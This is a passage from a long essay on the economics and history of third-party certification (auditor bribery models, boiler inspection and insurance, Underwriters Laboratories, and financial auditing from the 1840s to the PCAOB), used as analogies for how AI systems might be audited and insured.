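An auditor tempted to give a false pass has to weigh the gain against the business it might lose. Let *b* be the gain from a false pass, *p* the chance that somebody finds out, *m* the auditor's yearly profit and *r* the rate at which it discounts future money. A profit of *m* every year for ever is worth *m/r* today, so an auditor that loses everything when caught expects to lose *p* × *m/r*. It stays honest if

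*p* × *m* / *r* > *b*

Suppose the false pass is worth $100,000 and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, the auditor needs more than $200,000 a year in profit for honesty to be the better financial choice. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs more than $20,000 a year.

These simplified figures leave out conscience, lawsuits and prison, but they show how the lack of an agreed method can limit the number of honest firms. Suppose each client brings an auditor $10,000 a year in profit and the whole market has 100 clients. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, an honest auditor needs more than 20 clients, so the market has room for at most four such firms of equal size. At 50 per cent, it needs more than two clients, and the market has room for 33. An agreed method should raise the chance of detection, because a second auditor can repeat the test and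 show that the first result was false. Without one, the first auditor can always say it was measuring something else.

An agreed method may also reduce auditors' profits, since auditors who offer the same test have to compete on price. Lower profits make cheating more attractive. In this example detection became ten times more likely, so the method would still discourage cheating unless profits per client fell to less than a tenth of what they were.

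Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that shareholders can trust larger accounting firms more. An auditor who already knows a company's books can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it expects to profit from each client for years. It risks losing that profit from its other clients if they learn that it gave in to one, so a firm with more clients has more to lose. Mergers and one collapse have since reduced the eight largest accounting firms to four, though reputation was only one possible cause.

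*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models the same trade-off in a whole market. Product values are spread evenly, as in the hospital software example. The certifier can measure a product's value perfectly, but can take a bribe to certify it falsely. Buyers discover the true value after use, and once they catch a certifier lying, they never believe it again.

With the hospital's numbers, the certifier's most profitable fee is $25 if checking costs it nothing. At that fee, makers of products worth more than $50 buy a certificate. The remaining products are worth $25 on average, so they sell for $25. Half the makers pay the fee, so the certifier earns $12.50 per maker, averaged over all makers. A maker of worthless software could sell it for $100 instead of $25 with a false top certificate, so it would pay a bribe of up to $75 for one.

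Strausz's condition for honesty then reduces to the inequality above, except that detection is certain and the period is the time between one maker and the next instead of a year. The certifier refuses the bribe if $12.50 divided by the discount rate exceeds $75, so the rate must be below about 17 per cent. If two certifiers split the work equally, each earns $6.25 per maker but the bribe is still $75, so the rate must be below about 8 per cent. To be as trustworthy as one certifier with all the business, each would have to charge more or put more weight on future earnings.

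This is why Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. In his model, competing certifiers cut their fees to the lowest level at which buyers still believe them, and only a certifier with the entire market can be honest at that fee. He also finds that honesty may require a fee above the most profitable one. At a higher fee, fewer makers buy certificates, so uncertified products are better on average and sell for more, and a bad maker gains less by cheating. The effect is small in the hospital example, where a fee of about $29 raises the limit on the discount rate from 16.7 to 17.2 per cent.

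The same reasoning explains why makers hire an outsider instead of vouching for themselves. A maker that sells a new product now and then risks only its own future sales if it lies. A certifier that takes a bribe from one maker to lie risks its business with all of them.

Strausz assumes that buyers always find out what they bought, an assumption Darby and Karni dropped. If a hospital discovers a bad product only one time in twenty, the certifier's expected loss from taking a bribe falls to a twentieth, and even a monopolist may find the bribe attractive. A large certifier then has less reason than a small one to take the bribe, but may still take it. Strausz mentions that Andersen lost all public credibility after certifying Enron's false accounts, which shows that the punishment can be real. But Andersen was one of the largest auditors in the world, and its size did not prevent the failure.

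Large clients are also a problem, because an auditor that refuses to pass one may lose its fees. Those fees are part of what the auditor gains by giving in, so they belong on the right-hand side of the inequality. In Bolton and colleagues' model, agencies inflate ratings more for issuers that bring them more business. Bolton and colleagues also report that twelve firms accounted for 80 per cent of one sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages. The leading AI developers are similarly few, so an auditor that specialises in them cannot spread its risk over hundreds of clients as an accounting firm can.

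Large firms also have an advantage because buyers need a name they recognise. A hospital that cannot judge an audit can still judge the auditor's reputation, and EY and KPMG were well known long before they offered to audit AI. An agreed method would make an unknown firm's certificate easier to trust.

Governments can also cause concentration. In 1975 the American securities regulator began to designate credit rating agencies whose ratings it recognised. Seven firms were designated at first, and mergers reduced them to three. Other public bodies wrote the designation into their own rules, and an economist quoted by Bolton and colleagues called the result an "absolute barrier to entry". An accreditation scheme for AI auditors might have a similar effect if only a few firms could afford to qualify, even if it was meant to guarantee quality.

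### What a single certifier would disclose

Strausz's monopolist is honest and measures everything, but a monopolist may choose to publish little of what it measures. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds that, in the class of markets it studies, a single certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimum standard, and still takes a large share of the gains from trade.

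Suppose that every maker in the hospital's market has a certificate and that hospitals regard any product without one as worthless. The certificate shows only that the product was certified, so hospitals pay the average, $50, for all of them. Even the maker of the worst product would pay up to $50 for the certificate, because its product would sell for nothing without it. The certifier can therefore collect almost $50 from each maker, compared with the $12.50 that Strausz's certifier earns by measuring products accurately. Hospitals learn nothing that helps them choose. This argument is simplified and depends on hospitals assuming the worst about uncertified products.

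Lizzeri's certifier, unlike Strausz's, has no reason to take bribes, because a certificate that reveals almost nothing isn't worth a bribe. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) makes this point and adds that Lizzeri assumes quality is fixed before the certifier arrives. If makers can choose how much to invest in quality, a certificate has to convey some information, or no maker would have a reason to improve. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, find that a certifier that publishes less precise results may earn less but is harder to bribe. A pass mark may therefore be more trustworthy than a detailed score, though a buyer comparing two products that both passed would know less about them.

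*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models a single certifier facing sellers who know something, but not everything, about their own quality. The certifier can learn what sellers already know, for instance by offering an easy certificate and a demanding one and seeing which each seller chooses. It can also run tests that produce new information. The certifier maximises its profit by drawing out as much as possible of what sellers know while restricting the new information, in part because it can keep all the value created by sorting sellers. A dominant AI auditor that behaved this way would sort companies well by their own opinion of their systems, but would run fewer tests than buyers want. The missing tests could matter a great deal, because AI developers often do not know what their systems can do.

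Lizzeri shows that competition among certifiers can solve this problem by leading to full disclosure, while Bolton and colleagues find the opposite for rating agencies. The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions. Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they will reveal, and buyers draw rational conclusions from it. In Bolton and colleagues' model, rating agencies make no such commitment, clients can discard ratings they dislike, and some investors believe whatever the agencies publish. AI auditors today are closer to the rating agencies. A published method with a fixed pass mark would be the kind of commitment Lizzeri assumes, but a client could still hide a failure unless someone kept a record of every audit it requested.

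## Boilers and electrical goods

An insurer eventually learns whether a certificate was right, because it pays when the certified ship sinks or the certified boiler bursts. In eighteenth-century London, underwriters at Edward Lloyd's coffee house agreed to bear part of a voyage's losses in return for part of the profit, often without having seen the ship. The Register Society, founded in 1760, published its first list of ships for them in 1764. Retired sea captains surveyed the ships, grading each hull A, E, I, O or U and its equipment good, middling or bad. The society published its first rules for surveying only in 1834, 74 years after it began, when it also set up a permanent staff of surveyors. More than fifty organisations now class ships, and an owner who dislikes one society's verdict can try another. In 2009 the main international association of these societies barred its members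 from accepting a ship until the owner had made the improvements the ship's previous society had demanded.

### Explosions and the argument over their cause

Eighteenth-century steam boilers rarely ran above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. In the early nineteenth century engineers such as Richard Trevithick began to use pressures above 30 pounds, and by the 1840s Britain had thousands of these high-pressure boilers, many of them used by people who did not understand them. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports that users put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Britain recorded two boiler explosions in the first decade of the century, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, though the early counts almost certainly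 miss many.

Engineers and owners did not agree on why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then blew up. Another was that water pumped into a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into vapour at enormous pressure. After an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), a draft economic history of steamboat safety, describes the experiments, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The researchers found that water did not split inside a boiler, and that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure. They also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure, which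 gave inspectors good reason to look for weak metal.

The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. The confusion continued until at least 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents circulated long extracts in a printing of 10,000. In 1872 *Fallacious Theories of Boiler Explosions*, in the American magazine The Manufacturer and Builder, was still attacking the idea that electricity made boilers explode. By then companies had been selling boiler inspections for more than fifteen years.

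### A law without a test, then a law with one

Congress required boiler inspections on steamboats in 1838, but the law did not say how to inspect a boiler. Inspectors examined each one twice a year, and their only income from the work was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues write that even a careful visual inspection was essentially useless without a pressure test.

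In 1852, fourteen years after the first compulsory inspections, Congress set up a new system for passenger boats that included the first compulsory test. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they could order changes at any time. The government paid them. The law also required an adequate water supply and safety valves, one of them in a locked case, and it introduced licences for engineers and pilots.

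Langlois and colleagues found that boiler explosions on the western rivers fell from about 0.08 per million miles travelled by passengers and crew in 1825 to less than 0.006 in 1851, as craftsmen improved the boilers and steamboat ownership became more concentrated. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. When they extended the earlier trend past 1852, the actual rate from 1853 to 1860 averaged a little over a third of the projected one. They give much of the credit to the pressure test. But the 1852 law also changed who paid, who could run an engine and what equipment a boat carried, and a pump that kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked had come into wide use shortly before. The figures are therefore better evidence for the effect of the law as a whole than for any one part of it.

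### Inspection sold with insurance

Britain had no such law for boilers on land. When one exploded and killed somebody, a coroner's jury with no technical knowledge usually called it an accidental death. Sir William Fairbairn, an engineer who often gave evidence at these inquests, wanted boiler users to employ inspectors jointly. In January 1855, 271 of them formed what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. A member paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler, and received a written report after each inspection. The association only gave advice. Fairbairn also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

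The association initially lost no money if a boiler it had inspected burst. Its committee opposed insurance because it thought insurance would make owners careless, but some boiler users did not join because they wanted to be insured. In 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company began selling inspection and insurance together in Manchester. The association lost business to insurers, and in 1864 it agreed to accept financial liability for the boilers it inspected.

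Insurance gave inspectors a reason to be careful only if enough money was at stake. Bartrip reports that steam users often bought a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and that insurers sometimes decided the risk was too small to be worth inspecting.

The same combination reached the United States in 1866 with the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB. Its founders came from a science club in Hartford, Connecticut. According to HSB's website, most people at the time dismissed explosions as acts of God. Munich Re, the reinsurer that owns HSB, says club members reasoned that insurance would encourage owners to have boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection.

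Hartford had very little evidence on which to base its prices. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the fiftieth anniversary of boiler insurance in America, writes that the founders studied the "meager experience" of the English companies but probably relied mainly on their own judgement. Hartford charged between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured each year, with a higher rate for higher pressures and a minimum of $30. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year.

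One total loss at that plant would therefore have cost Hartford a hundred years of the customer's premiums. By 1916 boiler insurers spent about half their premium income on inspection. At that rate, $20 of the $40 would remain before commissions and office costs, enough to pay for one total loss every 200 years. If Hartford missed a fault, it could have to pay a large claim and lose its reputation.

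Inspectors at this time worked without a code. In January 1871, Hartford's inspectors made 522 visits and examined 1,030 boilers, 853 from the outside and 363 from the inside, according to figures reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). They tested only 106 with water pressure, nearly twenty years after Congress had required that test on passenger steamboats. They found 431 defects and considered 163 of them dangerous, including 25 of the 47 fractures but only 10 of the 54 blistered plates. They had no common rule for telling a dangerous blister from a harmless one. Customers also limited what inspectors could see. The chief engineer of a British insurer told Parliament in 1870 that most clients were reluctant to stop production for an internal examination, so his company had to cancel the policy or look only at the outside.

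These inspections gradually produced the evidence that the first underwriters lacked. In 1915, according to a table that Fitch reproduces, inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 as dangerous. They counted scale, corrosion, leaking seams and overloaded safety valves separately, and found 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

### Twenty-two stamps on one boiler

Hartford wrote its own boiler standards in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them the next year as its uniform specifications, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The industry then had a shared document, 23 years after Hartford's founding, but nobody had to follow it. No state had a legal boiler code in the nineteenth century, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

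On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts then wrote boiler rules. Ohio did the same after three boilers exploded together at a tin plate works in Canton in 1910, killing at least fifteen people. But each state or city could choose its own rules, and a manufacturer that sold across the country had to satisfy all of them. Brennan quotes the chairman of a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws as saying he had seen a boiler with 22 official stamps.

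Manufacturers now had a strong reason to want a single code. Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed one in 1911, according to ASME. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts boiler board, chaired the committee, which also included an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler makers. The committee published the first edition in 1915, 49 years after Hartford opened. Insurers had supplied much of the evidence and, in 1888, the first draft of an American standard, but the manufacturers' trade problem helped turn it into a common code.

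ASME had no power to enforce the code, and an inspector's approval in one state was not always accepted in another. In December 1919 Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, met his counterparts from other places to plan a joint body, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Myers described its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". The board commissioned inspectors, an early form of accreditation, and kept a register of boilers. By 1924 it had 338 commissioned inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its designation. ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states eventually wrote parts of the code into law.

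### How much inspection helped

In Britain, boiler explosions killed about 71 people a year in the 1860s and about 39 a year from 1880 to 1885, even though boiler use had grown greatly. The two figures come from different counts, but Bartrip judges that the differences do not affect the overall trend.

Inspection explains only part of that fall. In 1870 independent inspectors examined fewer than 20,000 of Britain's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and witnesses told Parliament that the owners who paid for inspection were the careful ones. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler but could not shut it down, and some owners kept using boilers that an insurer had rejected, occasionally with disastrous results. Meanwhile, makers were switching from wrought iron to mild steel and from hand to machine riveting. Bartrip also suggests better medical care, more careful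 managers and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880 as possible causes.

Inspected boilers had a good record. In 1896 the Manchester association recorded 44 explosions, only one of them in a member's boiler, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry. Careful owners would have had fewer explosions even without an inspector, so this comparison makes the association look more effective than it was.

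American figures leave a similar doubt. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reprints Hartford's records for 1880, which list 170 explosions and 259 deaths. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding, but gives no accident rate to compare with the 1880 figures. Railway locomotives provide some evidence from outside insurance, since most of their boilers were uninsured. These boilers exploded often, but Fitch cautiously reports a noticeable drop in explosions in the year or two before he wrote, after a federal commission took control of the boilers' design and inspection.

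Private inspection may also have delayed a stronger check. In 1869 three British members of Parliament introduced a bill for a national system of boiler inspection. Directors of a boiler insurance company went to London to lobby against it, and the bill lapsed without a debate. The law Parliament passed in 1882 required owners to report explosions and let officials investigate them, but it did not require anyone to inspect a boiler beforehand.

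### Merrill's laboratory

In the 1890s, fire insurers faced rising losses as electric wiring spread through buildings. William Merrill, an electrical inspector for the Boston fire underwriters, proposed a laboratory to test products for them, but they turned him down. He moved to Chicago in 1893, where he inspected the city's fire alarms and the electrical installations at the World's Fair. Two insurance organisations there gave him his first funding. He opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment in a fire insurance patrol station and signed its first test report on 24 March 1894. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

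UL tested products that might start a fire, such as wires, and products meant to stop or resist one, such as extinguishers and doors. At first it had no published standards, so its engineers had to work out how each product could fail and then try to make it fail that way. For example, an engineer could pass more current through a wire than it was meant to carry and watch whether the insulation charred. A manufacturer whose product failed could not look up the reason in a published standard.

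UL published its first standard in 1903, nine years after Merrill's first report. It covered tin-clad fire doors (wooden doors covered in sheet metal), so the gap doesn't show how long UL took to settle a method for electrical goods. Dozens of electrical standards followed. Another weakness of UL's early reports was that they described only the sample the maker had sent. To address this, in 1906 UL began regular inspections after the first test for products that needed closer attention, and it allowed those that passed to carry a UL label.

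UL could quickly become the standard writer because the insurers who benefited from fewer fires had already paid for its laboratory. Rival testers did not have to agree to share the cost or give up their private methods. UL's standards were common from the start because UL dominated the work, not because several testers had independently reached the same verdict. A new laboratory would have had to test against UL's standards or persuade insurers to trust unfamiliar ones, and UL remained the leading American laboratory for most of the twentieth century.

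The federal government opened the field to more laboratories in 1988, 94 years after Merrill's first report. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, had previously named UL and Factory Mutual in its rules, but now set up a programme to recognise any laboratory that met its requirements. Competitors can test against the same published standards, including those that UL wrote, so a manufacturer can look for a cheaper or faster laboratory without automatically getting an easier test. OSHA's recognition matters because a laboratory can still apply the standard carelessly.

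In 2012 UL moved testing and certification into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, and since 2022 a separate non-profit arm has handled standards. UL Solutions had revenue of $2.68 billion and a profit of $276 million in 2023. It went public in April 2024 at a valuation of about $7 billion, though the non-profit side kept control. Insurers started UL to reduce their own losses, but UL Solutions now has outside shareholders who profit when manufacturers buy more tests.

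### Why these methods could converge

Anyone could tell when a boiler had failed. Fitch writes that exploded boilers had travelled half a mile or more. If an insurer's inspectors missed a crack, both the insurer and the newspapers would hear about it. Hospitals that buy software for sorting patients, by contrast, may never learn of its errors.

Boiler explosions were also frequent enough for insurers to learn from them. An insurer that covered 1,000 plants and expected one in 200 to have an explosion each year would expect five claims a year. If its inspectors were overlooking something and the true rate was twice as high, it would receive about ten, and within a few years it would know that its inspections or its prices were wrong.

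Boilers are physical objects that change slowly, so one that passes inspection in January is still nearly the same in June. An iron plate of a given thickness and quality behaves much the same in Massachusetts as in Ohio, and an engineer can burst a boiler in a quarry to see where it gives way.

Even with these advantages, agreement took a long time. Congress had required a reliable pressure test on passenger steamboats 63 years before ASME published its code for boilers on land. Engineers knew how to test boilers long before owners, insurers and states had enough reason to test them the same way.

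### Could insurers do the same for AI?

Insurers might develop tests for AI in the same way. An insurer that pays for the damage an AI system does would want to inspect the system first, learn from its claims which faults matter, and eventually write a test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines certificates with insurance, is already trying this with business AI.

An insurer starting now, however, has few past losses to set prices from. It can't tell whether a client should pay 1 per cent of the sum insured or 10, or which test results predict a claim. Hartford's history partly answers this objection. It also began with little data, guessed its first rates and refined them as it collected premiums. It could do this because boilers kept exploding. An AI insurer could probably learn in the same way from failures that are common, cheap and easy to see, such as a customer-service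 chatbot promising refunds its owner doesn't offer.

The method works badly for failures that are rare or that hit many clients together. Suppose 10,000 companies buy cover, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious AI failure each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer receives about ten claims a year and can study what those companies had in common. If all 10,000 rely on the same AI model and fail together, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer has a 98 per cent chance of seeing none for twenty years (0.999 to the power of 20), and then it may receive 10,000 at once. In the years without claims, it would learn almost nothing about whether its test worked. Learning from claims is harder still if the model is updated every few weeks, because last year's claims involved a different version.

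Boiler insurers had a milder version of this problem, and data did not solve it. Fitch thought it impossible to predict when the largest disasters would come or what they would cost, and compared them to earthquakes. He advised providing the best possible inspection. Insurers also limited their potential losses. Until a few years before he wrote, they considered about $5,000 the proper average cover for one boiler, while the Brockton explosion destroyed property worth about $250,000. An insurer with such a cap has reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it pays no more than the cap for the largest ones.

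Insurers also care mainly about harm that their clients may have to pay for. In nineteenth-century Britain, injured workers rarely won damages, and for much of the century the law discouraged insurance against harm to the public. A boiler maker told Parliament that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". According to Fitch, new liability and compensation laws in the United States helped push boiler owners to buy much larger policies, which gave insurers more to lose from a bad inspection. AI insurers' interest in protecting the public will likewise depend on whether courts and legislatures make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

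## Company accounts

Investors may not learn for years that audited accounts were false, and may never learn if the company recovers. Financial auditors have therefore had less chance to learn from their mistakes than boiler insurers, who paid when their inspectors were wrong. British auditors were working by the 1840s, but the American profession first issued formal procedures in 1939, after a fraud that auditors would have discovered if they had visited the right warehouse.

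### Audits for shareholders and lenders

In 1844 Parliament required companies that registered under a new Act to appoint auditors and give shareholders a "full and fair" balance sheet. The Act contained no instructions on how to audit, and auditors did not need to know accounting. Companies often appointed one of their own shareholders, who had a reason to look hard at the books. An 1845 Act, which covered railways and other companies that Parliament set up individually, required auditors to own a share, which modern independence rules forbid.

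Parliament made audits optional in 1856, but many companies kept them. Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued in 1983 that managers have good reason to accept audits, because investors pay less for shares if they suspect managers will enrich themselves at the company's expense. Lenders also had an interest in audits, because some loan agreements limited dividends or further borrowing according to figures in the accounts. Parliament required audits for new limited-liability banks in 1879, after the City of Glasgow Bank, which had falsified its balance sheets, collapsed and ruined many of its shareholders. It extended the requirement to registered companies generally in 1900.

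This work helped build the accounting firms. William Deloitte opened an office in London in 1845, and Samuel Price did so in 1849. Such firms earned much of their early income from bankruptcies, and they saw how accounts went wrong when they reconstructed the books of failed businesses. Scottish accountants began forming chartered societies in 1854, and English accountants followed in 1880. Like the AI auditors' association of 2023, these societies first organized the people who did the work and let each auditor decide the procedure.

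Judges settled some of an auditor's duties. In 1896 the Court of Appeal considered the Kingston Cotton Mill, whose manager had overstated its stock of cotton and yarn for years. The auditors had accepted his figure each year, although comparing it with the company's own purchases and sales would have shown that something was wrong. The court did not hold the auditors liable. One judge called an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and another said that taking stock was no part of an auditor's duty.

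### American audits before the law required them

British investors in American railways and breweries sent accountants to the United States to check on those businesses, and Price Waterhouse opened a New York office in 1890. American companies then began to hire auditors for their own shareholders and banks. George Benston, an accounting scholar, found that 82 per cent of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange had an outside auditor in 1926. Chee Chow studied companies from the same year and found that those with more debt were more likely to have an outside auditor.

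*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks of AI, says investors before the 1930s had no standardised way to verify companies' claims. Audits were indeed not standardised, but most listed companies were already paying for them. In 1917 the Federal Reserve published a memorandum on auditing balance sheets, mainly to help banks judge borrowers, but auditors were free to ignore it.

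The stock market crash of 1929 and the scandals that followed led Congress to make audits compulsory. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require audited annual reports. At the 1933 hearings, senators asked whether government auditors should do the audits. Arthur Carter, who led New York's accountants, argued for private firms. When Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the auditors, he answered, "Our conscience." Congress left auditing to private firms, and neither Act specified the steps of an audit.

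### The warehouses in Canada

McKesson & Robbins was a large drug company audited by Price Waterhouse. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a swindler with a criminal record. With three brothers, who also used false names, he invented a trade in crude drugs supposedly stored in Canada. They forged the paperwork and pocketed some of the money the company paid out. At the end of 1937 the company reported assets of about $87 million. About $19 million of this did not exist, including $10 million of inventory and $9 million that customers supposedly owed.

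Price Waterhouse's staff compared the company's documents with one another and found that they agreed, because the conspirators had forged them to match. The auditors did not visit the warehouses or write to the customers, which normal practice at the time did not require. The fraud came out in December 1938, after the company's treasurer grew suspicious.

In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants issued *Extensions of Auditing Procedure*, which told auditors to attend the count of a client's stock and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them, where this was practicable and reasonable. Neither step needed new knowledge. But before 1939, an auditor who insisted on them would have had to charge more than a rival who did not, for a certificate that looked the same to investors. Once the profession expected these steps of every auditor, clients had less to gain by switching to one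 who skipped them.

In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The profession did not approve a written set until 1948. These standards were broad requirements, such as adequate training, independence and sufficient evidence, and later documents added the detail. Auditing is still less exact than a boiler test. Two auditors can attend the same stock count, agree that the drugs are there, and disagree about whether they are worth $10 million or $8 million. An auditor also has to judge which errors are large enough to matter to investors, so whether the accounts pass depends partly on opinion.

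### From eight firms to four

By the 1980s eight firms dominated the audits of large companies. All descended from businesses founded before the First World War, so the leading names were established long before the profession agreed on procedures. In 1989 Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross, leaving six. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged in 1998, leaving five.

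Congress later asked its investigative agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to explain the mergers. Partners told the investigators that their firms had needed to keep up with clients that were growing and expanding abroad. Merging was the quickest way to add offices in new countries and specialists in particular industries. It also spread the cost of new technology and training over more clients and gave the firms more capital to absorb losses. Some firms merged simply to avoid falling behind rivals that had already merged, according to GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003).

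The fifth firm, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after the energy company Enron did. Enron had moved debts and poorly performing assets into partnerships. Under the accounting practice of the time, it could leave a partnership off its balance sheet if outsiders controlled the partnership and supplied at least 3 per cent of its capital. In a partnership with $100 million of assets, $3 million from outsiders could therefore keep $97 million of debt off Enron's balance sheet. In November 2001 Enron admitted that some partnerships had not met the test and cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy the next month. The precise threshold had made the accounts easier to check, but it also meant that Enron's managers knew exactly how little outside money they needed.

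Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by Linda DeAngelo's reasoning about large firms, Andersen had little to gain by giving in to Enron. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. After the SEC began asking questions, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

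GAO found that only 13 per cent of Andersen's public clients chose a firm outside the remaining four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The largest clients moved to one of those four.

### How concentrated the market is

GAO measured concentration with the Hirschman-Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Eight equal firms would score 1,250 (8 × 12.5²), while four would score 2,500 (4 × 25²). American competition officials at the time considered a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

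In 2002 the Big Four audited 78 per cent of American public companies, but those companies accounted for 99 per cent of all public companies' sales. Covaleski, reporting on the same study for Accounting Today, noted that 88 per cent of the large companies surveyed would not consider a firm outside the Big Four. GAO studied the market again in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), and CPA Trendlines' *GAO* (2008) put the Big Four's share of the largest companies' audits at 98 per cent. In the survey for that study, 82 per cent of large companies said they had three or fewer firms to choose from, and about 60 per cent thought competition insufficient, according to Treasury & Risk's *GAO says four accounting firms is enough* (2008). Most small companies had far more auditors to choose from and were satisfied.

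In 2026 the Big Four audited about 80 per cent of listed American companies by stock market value, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The earlier figure of 99 per cent measures sales, so the two figures do not show that their share has fallen. Hundreds of small firms also remain. At the end of 2025, 1,444 firms were registered with the American audit regulator, though 863 of them did no audits of the kinds it oversees (caalley, *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits*, 2026).

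Smaller accounting firms have trouble joining the Big Four. A company with factories in forty countries needs an auditor with staff in all of them, and in 2003 the Big Four averaged more than five times as many professional staff below partner level as the next three firms. Investors and bankers hesitate to recommend an auditor they don't know. Many of the smaller firms told GAO that the risk of lawsuits and the cost of insurance made large clients less attractive than other work. Accounting firms are also partnerships, so they can't easily raise outside capital to expand.

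Fixed costs matter too. EY told Ho and Flook that it had invested $1 billion in technology and staff to improve its audits. To match this, a firm with a tenth of EY's revenue would have to spend ten times as much per dollar of revenue.

GAO tested whether price competition alone could produce so few large firms. In its simulation, clients chose auditors only by price, and the resulting market shares were close to the real ones. Simulated mergers of smaller firms did not create a serious rival to the Big Four for large clients. The simulation shows that high concentration is compatible with price competition, but doesn't prove that low costs caused it. GAO found no evidence in 2003 that the real mergers had harmed competition, and in 2008 it attributed higher fees to new rules and more expensive staff.

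### Why governments hesitate to let an auditor fail

A large company must file audited accounts every year, so it cannot go without an auditor. A bank might use one of the Big Four as its auditor, buy computer systems from another, and prefer not to hire a third because that firm audits its main competitor. If the bank's auditor collapsed, it would have only one firm left to choose, while hundreds of other companies would also be looking for a new auditor. In a follow-up survey, large companies told GAO that they worried about further consolidation and about how few alternatives the independence rules left them.

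In 2005, prosecutors had a case against KPMG for selling fraudulent tax shelters. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million. The government deferred prosecution, and the firm kept its audit clients. The attorney general explained the deferral by saying that convicting an organisation could harm innocent workers and even the national economy.

This leniency weakens the reason for trusting large auditors. In the earlier example, an auditor with a 5 per cent chance of being caught expected to lose $100,000 by cheating, as much as it gained. If the government fines the firm $200,000 but never lets it close, the expected loss falls to $10,000. Clients might still leave after a scandal, but they have only three other large firms to go to. Fines would have to be large enough to deter cheating without destroying the firm, or inspectors would have to catch bad audits much more often.

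### Auditing the auditors

Congress chose more inspection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a non-profit body under the SEC that registers auditors of public companies, inspects and disciplines them, and writes their auditing standards. The profession had written its own standards for more than sixty years. The Act also restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor.

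PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, largely by risk, and examine whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, without repeating the audit. If the standards require an auditor to test how a client estimated its bad debts, for example, and the files contain no such test, the inspector has a finding. The most serious findings, that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion, go into Part I.A of a public report, though the client's accounts may still be correct. Inspectors can make these findings because the standards set out what evidence an auditor needs. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee auditors of AI, and its inspectors would need comparable standards.

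The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and others at least once every three years. Only six firms currently meet the annual threshold. Ho and Flook give the percentage of each firm's inspected audits with a Part I.A finding:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| EY | 37 | 28 | 5 |
| KPMG | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| PwC | 18 | 16 | 9 |
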